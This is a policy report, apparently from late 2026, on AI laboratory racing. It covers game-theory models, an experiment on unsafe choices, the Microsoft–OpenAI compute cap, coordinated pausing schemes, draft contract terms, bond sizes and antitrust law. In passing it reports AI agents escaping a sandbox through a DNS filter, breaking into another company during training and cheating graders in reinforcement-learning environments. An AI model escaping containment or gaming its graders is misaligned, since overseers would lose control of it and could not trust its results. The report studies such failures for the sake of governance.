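A laboratory that adopts the limit alone achieves 27 to 30% of the reduction that the limit would achieve if it bound every laboratory. A fall from 75% to 57% would still be a large gain for the public, but the laboratory gives up almost all chance of winning the prize.

The rivals slow down a little, contrary to what laboratories usually fear. With one competitor out of contention, each of the other two already has about an even chance of winning, so it has less to gain from extra speed and more to lose in a catastrophe. But Gan finds that if the prize were smaller relative to what each laboratory keeps anyway, rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

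Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Audits could reduce the danger by making companies spend more on safety, but even raising that spending from 5% to 25% leaves a 53.6% probability of catastrophe. If audits instead made safety research more productive, racing laboratories would speed up, which would cancel 26 to 34% of the benefit. The model doesn't measure how well audits work in practice.

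### How far to trust Gan's numbers

All of these percentages depend on assumptions. Gan took four of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and a target used to set the productivity of safety research. Gan chose the prize's share of industry value, assumed that racing laboratories use 50% of their compute for research, and set κ to the value that makes them do so. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would help if laboratories race, but it can't be evidence that they will.

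If the probability of catastrophe under racing is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The rule still removes most of the danger, but the reduction shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

No value of κ makes 50% the racing share if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or carries less than about an 11.8% probability of catastrophe. The 11.8% threshold matters because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a fast takeoff, so their figures should be lower than Gan's, but a reader who accepts them has reason to doubt the calibration. Laboratories still race when the calibration fails. With the original κ and a 12-month takeoff, they put 95% of their compute into research.

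The model also leaves out two things that matter for a pause. Laboratories in the model earn nothing from customers during the period, so they have no quarterly revenue to protect. Each also picks a single research share for the whole period, so it cannot pause, watch what the others do and start again.

### Pacing, trust and hidden progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, but the firms can stably "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects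 the other to do.

A small change to the payoff table shows how both can be stable. Suppose the danger depends only on the most advanced model, so that a single racing laboratory costs each of them 6 and a second racer adds nothing:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | −5, 5 |
| A races | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

A now does best by doing what B does. If A is confident that B will hold back, A will hold back too, without the threat of a penalty. Inspections and reliable information might then be enough to keep both from racing. They would not be enough in the original table, because A would race even if it knew that B was holding back. Nobody knows which table is closer to the truth, and the laboratories may disagree.

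Fudenberg and Koh also calculate what a firm loses by slowing down alone. In their example, the danger is in the middle range, and a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, then races again. Its future profits are worth 0.340 for each unit of current profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.345 it would have had by racing throughout. By their formula, two level firms that both stayed slow forever would get 0.40 each. Their equilibrium requires more of a leader than the 1.5% loss suggests. The firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, so a leader that wants both firms to slow must first give up its lead.

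Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their progress. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that secretly races for six months gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before its rival can react. The original payoff table gives a sense of how much delay an agreement can stand. Suppose the laboratories play it every month, each values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's, and both race forever once one discovers that the other has cheated. Mutual restraint is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. Cheating for n months before discovery is worth

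8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9),

which is 59.7 after 13 months and 61.7 after 14. With these numbers, the agreement holds if each laboratory can detect cheating within 13 months. A less patient laboratory, or one that gained more from cheating, would have to face detection sooner.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, to reveal progress before release. This would help most when danger is moderate. At low danger the firms race even with full information, and at high danger they can sustain pacing however late they learn of each other's progress. Public announcements are a poor substitute. A rival that held back in response to OpenAI's September pause would have lost the three weeks before OpenAI announced its restart.

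### An experiment on racing

Most of these arguments assume that people respond rationally to payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as the heads of two imaginary companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 when the opponent chose Safe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game, and whoever had moved further won 100 points, worth £2.

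The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. On average, they chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds when the maximum was 10%, and in 56% when it was 60% or 90%. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in 56% of rounds had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

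The researchers had predicted that a 90% maximum would deter people more than a 60% one, and that people's willingness to accept riskier gambles would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players imitated their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were about 2.4 times as high.

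Falling behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe choices, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). In simpler versions that pooled all situations, players who were *ahead* chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly.

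The experiment is some evidence that both recklessness and caution can spread between competitors, but it can't show how strongly laboratories would copy one another. The players risked only a few pounds, and a setback harmed only the winner, so the game left out the shared danger that gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Every group also faced the same competition, so the experiment didn't measure how people behave without a rival.

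### Investors and customers

Anthropic warned in its share-offering prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar limits, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Older models also lose value quickly. Morningstar, an investment research company, found that the price of the same amount of text at the same level of performance had fallen 97% since the end of 2024.

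These figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay costs. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. If new models drove all of this growth, and a six-week delay set the whole curve back by six weeks, later revenue would be lower by

1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16%.

This is probably too high, because existing models keep gaining customers and Anthropic released improved versions of two of them in November. But the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, however its business does. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.24 billion and lost $104 billion, according to Világgazdaság's *Megroppantak az MI-részvények, befékeztek a befektetők* (2026).

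Investors pressed hard for a lower price before the listing. In early October some had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, but a month later potential buyers were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reports that they were also waiting to see whether revenue growth had picked up again in October. The press mostly blamed the lower valuations on slowing growth and a wider fall in technology shares.

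Anthropic disclosed the delay to pretraining in its prospectus, and the share sale still succeeded. The company raised more than $120 billion and reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, then its shares fell 9% on the second, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*. Investors therefore seem willing to accept a delay of some weeks, but they might react differently to one long enough to affect revenue.

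OpenAI was not publicly traded, and Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026) reported in September that its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered a listing "ill-advised". Its private investors were still comparing it with Anthropic. Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause coincided with complaints from shareholders, after second-quarter revenue rose only 18%, to $6.7 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release its next model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI could therefore pause without immediately losing sales, but it did so when its investors were most likely to object.

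In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patient firms are more likely to pace themselves. Pressure to show growth every quarter makes mutual restraint less likely, because a company under that pressure gives less weight to a disaster some years away, as an impatient firm does.

The heads of the laboratories don't agree that they need a common rule. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all said they supported pacing after Amodei called for it in September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). OpenAI had also paused without waiting for its rivals. But a company deciding alone will weigh the danger to itself more heavily than the danger to everyone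 else, so voluntary pauses may not replace a common rule.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Even if every American laboratory agreed to slow down, foreign developers might not. Axios reports that laboratories and policymakers in the United States fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

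If American laboratories paused while foreign developers kept their present pace, six weeks would use up about a third of that lead and four months would use up all of it. Developers of open models probably wouldn't keep that pace, though, because they learn partly from the leading models, for example by training on their answers, and would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. Nobody has measured how much this would slow them, and how long a purely American limit could last depends largely on it. Gan leaves foreign competition out of the calculations.

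Open models could also weaken the race by making a lead less valuable. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability research at once, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. But real releases come later and leave out much of the research, and customers still pay heavily for the best model, so there is still a reward for being first. At Vercel, a service that routes requests to different AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money.

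### Whether the 2026 pauses disprove the prediction

Taken literally, the claim that no laboratory will slow down alone is false. But the payoff table offers only a single choice between restraint and racing, while a real laboratory can restrain itself for two weeks. Gan's contest formula gives an idea of what a short delay costs. For one of three level laboratories, with Gan's values for the prize, it gives:

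| Delay | Chance of winning the prize | Loss of the laboratory's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% |
| 11 days | 33% | 1% |
| 6 weeks | 31% | 3% |
| 6 months | 24% | 14% |
| 12 months | 17% | 25% |

The exact figures mean little because Gan chose κ to fit an assumed race, but they show why a laboratory might accept a delay of a few weeks and refuse one of a year, even if it considered only its own value. A six-week delay would be worthwhile if it made the laboratory about 4% more likely to avoid a catastrophe.

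The pauses also protected the laboratories that made them. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents. Another breach could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation, and OpenAI would have borne most of the harm. In terms of the payoff table, the racer's own cost had temporarily risen above what it could gain by racing. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way because no incident prompted it, but Anthropic did want time to protect the model's weights, which are among its most valuable property.

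It is also unclear whether any laboratory slowed down because another had. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments in the same summer as OpenAI's first pause, but it had recently had security incidents of its own. A better test would be whether a laboratory keeps holding back to prevent harm mostly to other people, even after a rival has released a clearly better model. No laboratory had done this by early December 2026, though Anthropic may face the choice if it extends its delay beyond January.

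The pauses are therefore good evidence that laboratories will accept short delays on their own, but hardly any evidence about long delays, which Gan's estimates suggest matter most. In those estimates, even a year's delay that bound all three laboratories left a 47% probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's delay lasted six weeks, about a ninth of a year.

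## Writing contracts that hold a developer to a limit

A laboratory may accept a delay of a few weeks on its own, but for a longer one it needs some assurance that its rivals will wait too. In the payoff table for two laboratories, a penalty of 3 for racing made both hold back, provided both faced it. A contract can create such a penalty without new legislation. At least one contract has already capped the size of the models a major technology company could train, although the parties later negotiated most of the cap away.

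### The compute cap in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019. Their agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental work, and from training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called this "a big limitation" for a company of its size (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). The technology news site The Decoder relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the bar on AGI was to last until 2030.

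The cap probably protected OpenAI's commercial position and had little to do with safety. It is still evidence that two companies can write a training limit into a contract, and that the limit can constrain the company that accepts it. Goldman and Kahn describe the cap's unit both as calculations per second and as a rough measure of the total calculations used in training, but these are different limits. A cluster held to 10²⁰ FLOP per second would still perform 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and twice as many in 200. A contract that caps RL should therefore limit total FLOP rather than FLOP per second.

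In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others. Compute thresholds remained only for models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's intellectual property before OpenAI declared AGI, and they were far above the compute then used to train leading models. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment. Microsoft's published list of the new terms doesn't mention compute thresholds, so it is unclear whether any remain.

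Several of the deal's terms also depended on when OpenAI reached AGI, which the parties struggled to define. The programmer Simon Willison has traced the changes. A 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI didn't have to earn the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding that it could. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026 the parties dropped the clause, The Decoder reported. A trigger for an RL limit should be something much easier to observe, such as an agent connecting to an outside computer.

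### Who else could demand a limit

Rival laboratories have the most to offer one another, because each can promise to slow down if the others do. None has announced a binding promise of this kind. The signatories of the White House Accord only "believe" that each company "should" adopt certain controls. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticises this wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Any government lawyer would replace both words with "will" or "shall" in a CFIUS agreement, since nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise to believe something. CFIUS agreements are a good model for drafters because they already compel private companies to do or not do certain things, and by law they must be effective,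 verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

A contract can give an auditor access to a laboratory, permission to publish and the right to warn others. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that no laboratory seems to have described who outside it can stop anything. They propose letting the auditor block training runs above a stated compute threshold, the release of models above a stated capability level, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. All the laboratories would pay into one fund for the auditing, so that none pays its own auditors.

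Their precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house examined members when rumours spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the others' trust to keep its depositors. Laboratories have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they would lose much less by leaving it.

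Large customers could ask a developer to guarantee that it trained a model within a stated limit, to report incidents, and to let them cancel the contract if it broke the limit. Public buyers could put the same terms in every tender. These are proposals, though business customers are starting to look at the subject. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

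Cloud companies could stop a training run by cutting off access to the chips. One proposal is to write into their terms of service that they will restrict access during an agreed pause. A California bill, as summarised by Baker McKenzie, would have gone further by requiring operators of computing clusters to vet their customers, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down a customer's training promptly. Cloud companies have little reason to volunteer for this. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement committed it to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so switching OpenAI off would have hurt both Microsoft's sales and the value of its stake. A company that sells chips outright has even less control after delivery.

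Sellers of RL environments could license them on the condition that the laboratory reports every cheat its models find. But the sellers are small compared with their customers, and some don't know whether a customer uses an environment for RL. The laboratory could more realistically demand terms from the seller, such as a refund if an audit finds that the grader rewards cheating.

Investors could release money in stages, each dependent on a clean audit, and insurers could require a limit as a condition of cover. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to impose such conditions, but don't report that any have.

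### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), developed the most complete scheme for connecting such contracts. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and it has five steps:

1. Laboratories test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
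3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who makes each step happen:

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the rivals | Who enforces the pause | Who allows a restart |
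|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or a third party | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A third party | The developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
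| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

In a pausing agreement, the laboratories sign one contract with each other, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. With a mutual auditor, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same outside organisation. Each laboratory lets the auditor tell the others when one of its models fails, and promises to pause when told that another laboratory's model has failed. Separate contracts may ease the competition-law problem raised by a direct agreement between rivals. Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what laboratories might accept, but they ultimately want a legal requirement.

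The case for an auditor is even stronger for a limit on RL, because telling rollouts from customer traffic requires a laboratory's internal logs, which no laboratory will want to show a competitor. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which having one laboratory scrutinise another was among the least popular measures, though more respondents favoured it than opposed it.

The pauses of 2026 were all voluntary. After OpenAI's failure of 20 September, a mutual auditor would have told Anthropic, Google and the others that an agent had escaped through a DNS filter. Each would then have stopped its own runs behind similar filters until it had tested the filters, and OpenAI would not have had to wait 11 days while its rivals trained.

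The 2023 scheme does not define what counts as a "similar" model. Similarity is easier to define for failures in RL, because a contract can name the faulty part. If a laboratory finds that the grader in an environment it bought rewards cheating, and the supplier also serves its rivals, the auditor can ask who else uses that environment.

Laboratories could also abuse a coordinated pause. A leading laboratory might trigger one dishonestly to delay its competitors, and one that has fallen behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hope that transparent tests and whistleblowers would expose this. A pause can also end in a sudden jump in capability if developers keep improving their methods on small models and then apply all the improvements at once. A limit that lets development resume only at a fixed pace would make the increase more gradual.

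### Signing only if others sign

A laboratory that signs first risks being the only one to slow down. An assurance contract removes this risk because it binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding works the same way, since backers usually pay only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose a contract between laboratories A and B takes effect only once both have signed, and the payoffs are those in the original table. If B signs, A gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing, because without A's signature the contract never starts and both race. If B refuses, A gets 0 whether or not it signs, because its signature alone doesn't bind it to hold back and get −2. A therefore loses nothing by signing, and gains if B signs too. Once the contract is in force, A could still get 8 instead of 6 by secretly racing, so the contract also needs inspections and a penalty.

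Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, much as a treaty takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes the same kind of threshold for employees. Each would promise to leave capability work for at least K months if at least N colleagues at every frontier laboratory also signed.

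With more than two laboratories, the threshold is difficult to choose. If every laboratory must sign, none can profit by staying out, but any one can block the agreement. This could easily happen, given Zuckerberg's doubts about a slowdown. If four signatures out of five are enough, each laboratory will hope to be the fifth and race while the others wait. A threshold based on computing power is probably better than a count of companies, because it ensures that the largest developers take part without giving any small one a veto. The contract would also need a term limiting what outsiders can gain.

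### Draft terms for a reciprocal limit

The wording below brings together ideas from the pauses of 2026 and the proposals above. The numbers are placeholders.

1. Start. This agreement takes effect when laboratories that together control 80% of the computing power for frontier training have signed. Until then nobody owes anything, and a trustee keeps the signatures secret.
2. Measured quantity. No signatory will spend more than 3×10²⁵ FLOP of RL on a model and its descendants in any six months. The total includes weight updates, graders and every rollout, whether or not the signatory trains on it. A model that learns from another model's answers takes on that model's total.
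3. Trigger. A signatory will stop a run within an hour if an agent makes an unapproved outside connection, if the signatory cannot rule out a capability on the agreed list, or if the auditor finds cheating in more than 1% of the passing rollouts it samples. The auditor will tell the other signatories which part failed, and they will stop every run that uses the same part. A run may restart when the auditor accepts a safety case for it.
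4. Inspection. A signatory will give the auditor the start date and compute budget of each large run in advance. The auditor will work inside the laboratory, read its logs and draw a new sample of rollouts after every 10²⁴ FLOP.
5. Remedy. Each signatory will deposit a bond with the trustee. A signatory that exceeds the limit or hides a run will forfeit the bond to a fund for safety research, and will neither use nor release the resulting model for six months. An arbitrator will decide disputes within ten days, and the run will stay stopped until then.
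6. Exit. A signatory may leave after six months' notice. The limit and the bond will apply throughout the notice period, and will pass to any company that takes over the signatory or its models.
7. Non-signatories. If an outsider releases a model that the auditor judges clearly better than every signatory's, the limit will rise by a quarter for all signatories. The signatories will not punish outsiders or refuse to deal with them.

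According to the legal news site Lawfare, Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Here the third and fifth terms specify these. The notice period is longer than the example run's 75 days, so a laboratory that gets a tempting result can't give notice and then finish the run outside the limit.

The rising limit adapts an idea from *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, which proposes a minimum gap between one laboratory's frontier releases. If an outsider races ahead, the signatories shorten the gap together. Small adjustments make it less likely that one outsider's success ends the agreement. They also give signatories who secretly want a higher limit a reason to welcome that success. Anyone can check a minimum gap with a calendar, but it restrains releases, not training.

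### How large the bond must be

The fifth term works only if breaking the limit costs more than it brings in. Suppose a developer gains G by breaking the limit, and the auditor catches it with probability p. If caught, it forfeits the bond B. On average the bond costs a cheater pB, so cheating doesn't pay if pB > G, or

B > G / p.

If the gain is $3 billion and the auditor catches 60% of breaches, the bond must exceed 3 / 0.6 = $5 billion. Weaker detection raises the amount quickly:

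| Chance of detection | The bond must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $3.3 billion |
| 60% | $5 billion |
| 30% | $10 billion |
| 10% | $30 billion |

A drop in the chance of detection raises the bond more when that chance is already low. A fall from 60% to 50% adds $1 billion, while a fall from 20% to 10% adds $15 billion.

The formula assumes that a developer keeps its gain after the auditor catches it. If the contract can take away the whole gain, for example by forbidding any use of the model, a developer that cheats profits only when it escapes detection. The bond then has to exceed (1 − p)G / p, which is $2 billion. With a six-month ban, the required bond would fall between the two amounts, because the developer would still have the model afterwards.

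More inspections also help. The example run would have 16. If each has only a 6% chance of revealing a breach, and the chances are independent, the auditor catches

1 − 0.94¹⁶ ≈ 63%

of breaches. Doubling the quality of each inspection to 12% raises this to 87% and lowers the bond to about $3.4 billion. The chances may not be independent, however. A developer that hides a run on a cluster the auditor has never heard of will probably pass all 16.

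The auditor may also accuse an innocent developer. If this happens 2% of the time, a developer that obeys the limit still expects to lose 0.02B, so only the difference between 60% and 2% deters cheating. The required bond rises slightly, to 3 / 0.58 ≈ $5.2 billion. Honest signatories each expect to lose about $100 million, so they will want a good arbitrator.

The gain is the hardest number to estimate. A six-week delay might cost Anthropic up to 16% of its revenue, or about $2.7 billion in a quarter like the third of 2026. On that basis, $3 billion is a reasonable estimate of the gain from a breach that gives a developer a six-week lead for one quarter. But managers may believe that the lead decides who dominates the industry. Under Gan's contest formula, a six-week delay costs a laboratory 3% of its expected value. If a six-week lead is worth as much to a company valued at $2 trillion,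 the gain is $60 billion and the bond must exceed $100 billion, which is most of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. Gan's formula assumes a fierce race, so this figure is probably too high. Still, a bond large enough to deter a breach for ordinary commercial gains may be far too small to deter a laboratory that thinks it is about to win.

A deposit costs a developer money even if the developer never forfeits it. If the trustee earns 4% on the money and the developer could have earned 10%, a $5 billion deposit costs $300 million a year. Anthropic could afford this, but a smaller developer might not. A smaller developer would also gain less from a breach, so the contract could set each deposit according to the developer's revenue.

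### Damages, renegotiation, secrecy and slow courts

Without a bond, a laboratory whose rival had broken the limit would have to sue for its losses and show which customers had left because of the extra RL rather than the rival's price, larger pretraining run or better product. People whom a dangerous model might harm are not parties to the contract and would usually have no claim under it. A fixed sum avoids both problems, but American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. They may reject one that seems meant to punish, such as a bond based on the cheater's gain. To answer this objection, the drafters could record an estimate of the harm to the other signatories. They could also have the trustee return the deposit in instalments, as a reward for each quarter of compliance, though a judge might still treat that as a penalty.

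Even a valid penalty may not stop a training run. Alaga and Schuett point out that courts in many countries rarely force a company to perform a contract, so a developer can break the limit and pay the penalty. They suggest tying penalties to revenue and making them large enough to deter this. A $5 billion penalty would have been about 15% of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026.

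Renegotiation is a more serious weakness. Only the parties can normally enforce a contract, and they can also cancel it by agreement. Microsoft and OpenAI changed theirs twice in six months once the old terms no longer suited them. If every signatory to a reciprocal limit came to prefer racing, perhaps because a new method made the prize look larger, they could release one another at a single meeting. Any change should therefore require the consent of an outsider with no stake in any laboratory, such as a foundation or public body that holds the bonds. A 90-day delay before a published amendment took effect would also give employees, customers and governments time to object.

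Auditing could also be a weak point, because laboratories will hesitate to show outsiders their training methods or weights. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets among the legal risks of such arrangements, along with allocating liability, directors' duties to shareholders and private lawsuits. Alaga and Schuett suggest that auditors could examine the most sensitive material in rooms with no network connection, but warn that auditors will rarely be as well protected against theft as a laboratory. The parties may also want to keep the contract itself confidential. Much of what outsiders know about the 2023 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI comes from leaked documents and unnamed sources. If a limit is secret, employees can't tell when their company is breaking it. The signatories could publish the limit, the trigger and the names of those bound, and share the logs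 only with the auditor.

Courts are also too slow. A large commercial lawsuit can take years, far longer than the example run. A judge can order a company to stop while the case continues, but must first understand the technical dispute well enough to do so. The draft terms therefore stop the run automatically, put the money in the trustee's hands beforehand and give an arbitrator ten days to rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend something similar, with a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend and a fast right of appeal. A mistaken ten-day stop would lengthen the example run by 13%. The company can recover from that expensive delay, but a ruling a year after the model's release can't undo the training.

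Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract is least likely to hold a developer when it is most needed, because a developer told to stop years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They propose that investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers require supervision as a condition of doing business, so that withdrawal costs more than the bond. They expect this to hold only willing developers.

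### Whether buyers will pay for accountability

Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that this pressure could make accountability profitable. Laboratories earn money when other organisations use their models for real decisions. A bank has to defend its loans to a regulator and a hospital has to answer to patients for its diagnoses, so both can deploy a model faster if they can show who checked it, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome. The first laboratory to supply this information should therefore sell more. Buyers apply the requirement across borders, so no treaty is necessary.

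The authors then admit that "this is not automatic." If buyers, insurers and owners don't ask for accountability and act on the answers, the laboratory that goes first bears the burden and gains nothing, and only a law can make competition fair. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a commercial interest in the demand for it.

Buyers' behaviour so far gives the argument mixed support. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, which suggests that customers mainly pay for capability. But customers suffer when a model cheats or overstates what it has done, so they have a reason to ask how a developer tests its graders. They have less reason to care about harm to others. For example, a hospital that uses a model for billing loses nothing when the same developer's agents break into another company during training.

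Buyers are unlikely to pay for a long delay. If a six-week delay lowers a laboratory's revenue by 16%, the remaining revenue has to rise by

1 / (1 − 0.16) − 1 ≈ 19%

to make up for it. If only regulated customers such as banks and hospitals care, and they provide a quarter of the revenue, they would have to spend about 76% more. The 16% is a high estimate, but even half of it would require them to spend about 35% more. An embedded auditor or a record of who approved each run costs far less, and a few large buyers could make that worthwhile by refusing to sign without it.

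Governments could ask for more than private buyers because they purchase on a large scale and can set the same conditions for every supplier. If a defence ministry accepted bids only from developers that had posted a bond and admitted the auditor, a developer that raced would lose the contract, and no developer would have to negotiate with a rival. The ministry would have to keep to this rule even when the best model came from a developer that had refused these conditions.

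## Keeping agreements between laboratories within competition law

Rival laboratories that promise one another to train less may break competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. A ministry's conditions for its suppliers are different, because each developer can decide alone whether to meet them. In the payoff table for two laboratories, mutual restraint raised each one's result from 0 to 6, but the table left out their customers, who might wait longer for better models. Competition law exists largely to protect customers, so a contract that ends the race could be illegal.

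### Why a pause may count as an unlawful restriction

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are usually illegal per se.

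Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like a restriction of output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it that way, the plaintiffs would only have to prove that the agreement existed. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would help prove it. An assurance contract would be especially good evidence, since it takes effect only when enough rivals have signed.

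The laboratories would ask for the rule of reason instead. *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football, gives them some support. The Court declined to apply the per se rule because a sports league can't exist unless competing teams agree on the rules, though it still ruled against the NCAA. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that a pause run by an independent auditor, using objective tests, could support a similar argument. That argument would be hard to win, since laboratories already sell models without agreeing on rules.

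Even under the rule of reason, a safety motive might not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts judge whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public. A laboratory that says racing is too dangerous makes much the same argument as the engineers. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the laboratories.

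The laboratories would do better to argue that their cooperation improves the product. Joint work on graders can make models more reliable, which customers want. A cap on training is harder to defend this way, because customers would get less capable models or wait longer for better ones.

European Union law is more explicit about slowing innovation. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Article 101 allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A safety benefit to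 consumers might therefore count for more in Europe than in the United States. A separate regulation exempts many joint research projects on the presumption that they meet these conditions, but it doesn't protect agreements to limit output. The laboratories would still have to judge for themselves whether a cap qualified, and the Commission could later disagree.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

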